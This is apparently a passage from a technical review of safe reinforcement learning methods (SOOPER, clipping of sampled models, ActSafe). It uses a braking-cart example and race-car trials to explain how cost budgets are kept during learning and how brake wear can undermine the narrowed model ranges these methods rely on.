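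where the future cost assumes that the machine takes the new policy's action now and follows the prior policy afterwards. The estimate includes a charge for model uncertainty, as in SPiDR. If the sum is below the budget, the new policy acts. Otherwise, the prior policy chooses the action.

Suppose the cart is 2.3 m from the wall at 4 m/s, and the new policy proposes coasting for another 0.1 seconds, which would leave a gap of 1.9 m. With the original brake range, the prior policy might be unable to stop from there, so it takes over and brakes. Once the range has narrowed to 4.8–5.2 m/s², the prior policy needs at most 1.67 m to stop, so the cart may coast. At 1.9 m, another step of coasting would leave only 1.5 m, so the prior policy takes over.

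After each real run, the program refits its models and trains the new policy in them. A simulated run ends wherever the prior policy would have taken over, and the new policy gets a low estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from that point. The new policy therefore learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can earn more without one. Ending runs this way turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, with no Lagrange multiplier. A bonus for uncertain states encourages exploration.

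Without the early endings, SOOPER's policy continued to incur high costs on two simulated tasks because training gave it no signal that the prior policy had intervened. *CBF-RL* reports a similar problem with a policy trained with a filter but no penalty.

The safety theorem relies on assumptions similar to ActSafe's, and also requires the prior policy to be safe under every model that is plausible at the start. Under these assumptions, the expected cost of every run stays within budget with high probability. Another theorem bounds the total reward lost during learning, whereas ActSafe's theorem covers only the reward of the final policy. The proof requires a very large penalty for uncertainty. With γ = 0.99, seven state variables and a maximum cost of 1, the penalty's weight is at least 360 times the ratio of the error-bar multiplier to the noise. In simulation, larger weights made the policy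 safer and smaller ones led to more reward, so an engineer would have to tune this weight too.

SOOPER's average cost, measured over 128 test runs at a time, stayed within budget throughout learning on five simulated tasks with altered dynamics. SOOPER also learned to drive a real remote-controlled race car, at 60 control steps per second, to a goal behind three tyres. It started with a prior policy from a simulator. In five training runs, it ended with roughly twice that policy's reward, and the average cost stayed within budget throughout. Results were similar when the prior policy came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, about ten minutes of data.

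This is stronger evidence than a simulated test, but it comes from only five training runs, and the paper reports average costs, not collision counts.

### Clipping the sampled models

Vignola and colleagues use data to correct their sampled models, each of which must meet the budget separately. The program draws the models once, before learning starts. After every real run, it updates the error bars and clips any prediction outside them to the nearest edge.

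For the cart, suppose the sampled brake strengths are 4.1, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.6 m/s². Clipping them to the error bars from the measured stops changes them to 4.8, 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2 m/s², and the longest stopping distance falls from 1.95 m to 1.67 m. If the true value lies within the error bars, clipping can't move a sample further from it, so a sample that started close to the real system stays close.

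Each new policy maximises reward under the average prediction while passing through at least a set amount of uncertainty. If the highest-reward policy already meets this requirement, the requirement has no effect. If no safe policy can meet it, little is left to learn within the safe set, so the program stops exploring and returns the best policy that is safe in every sample.

The final policy is provably close to the best one that the program can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. This condition can exclude good policies. For example, a car that passes a tyre on the left can't learn to pass on the right by gradually changing its steering, because the policies in between would hit the tyre. To switch sides, it would have to go through policies that stop before the tyre.

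In simulations with Gaussian processes, the method stayed within its limits on a pendulum and a cart-pole, while a version that checked only the average prediction exceeded the limits on both tasks.

Vignola and colleagues then used the same kind of race car as in the SOOPER trial. Because the car's commands and position measurements arrive late, they gave the policy a short history of both, from which a model can learn the delay. They trained five neural networks on 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but suboptimal policy, then let the car learn over 75 runs. They repeated this three times. The car earned more reward than its starting policy and, on average, stayed within its cost budget throughout. A version that used the mean of the five cost predictions incurred higher costs.

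The budget was 15 units of collision energy, which allowed light contact with the tyres. Vignola and colleagues say their theorems don't cover the neural-network version, so the real trial supports the approach but doesn't confirm the guarantee.

CERL, SOOPER and Vignola and colleagues' method all limit expected cost, and their papers leave limits on individual states to future work. The methods therefore still need a safety margin near a wall. The SOOPER and Vignola papers also leave open how to learn without resets between runs, which many working machines don't allow.

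### When the brakes wear

The guarantees for ActSafe, SOOPER and the sampled models all assume that the real dynamics stay the same. But brakes wear, so a narrowed range that was once correct can become wrong. The table shows what happens to a cart at 4 m/s as its brakes weaken.

| True brake strength | Starts braking at 1.67 m (range 4.8–5.2) | Starts braking at 2.0 m (range 4–6) |
|---|---|---|
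| 5.0 m/s² | stops 7 cm short | stops 40 cm short |
| 4.6 m/s² | hits the wall at 0.8 m/s | stops 26 cm short |
| 4.4 m/s² | hits the wall at 1.2 m/s | stops 18 cm short |
| 4.0 m/s² | hits the wall at 1.6 m/s | stops exactly at the wall |

More data may not correct the error. In the theory behind all three methods, a model must fit within every earlier set of error bars as well as the latest, so the plausible range can shrink but never widen. A model that weights all data equally also adapts slowly to changes. If braking strength was 5.0 m/s² in 100 old stops and 4.4 m/s² in five new ones, the average is still 4.97 m/s².

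SOOPER's prior policy doesn't solve this problem. It can stop a cart that brakes at 4.4 m/s² if it takes over when the gap is 2.0 m. But the takeover rule relies on the narrowed range, so the policy might not take over until the gap is 1.7 m, which is less than the 1.82 m the cart needs to stop.

An engineer can let the range widen again as the data age. If the brakes lose at most 0.02 m/s² per day, the lower end of the range falls from 4.8 to 4.6 m/s² after ten days, and the cart should start braking at 1.74 m. A few hard stops on open floor can then justify a narrower range or show that the brakes have worn. The program should discard old measurements and return to the original range of 4–6 m/s² as soon as any stop falls outside the narrowed one.

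These checks work for gradual wear, because ordinary stops reveal it before it becomes dangerous. If oil gets on the brakes between two stops, the checks may not detect the problem before a collision. In that case, only a policy that still starts braking at 2.0 m is safe, provided the brakes still deliver at least 4 m/s².
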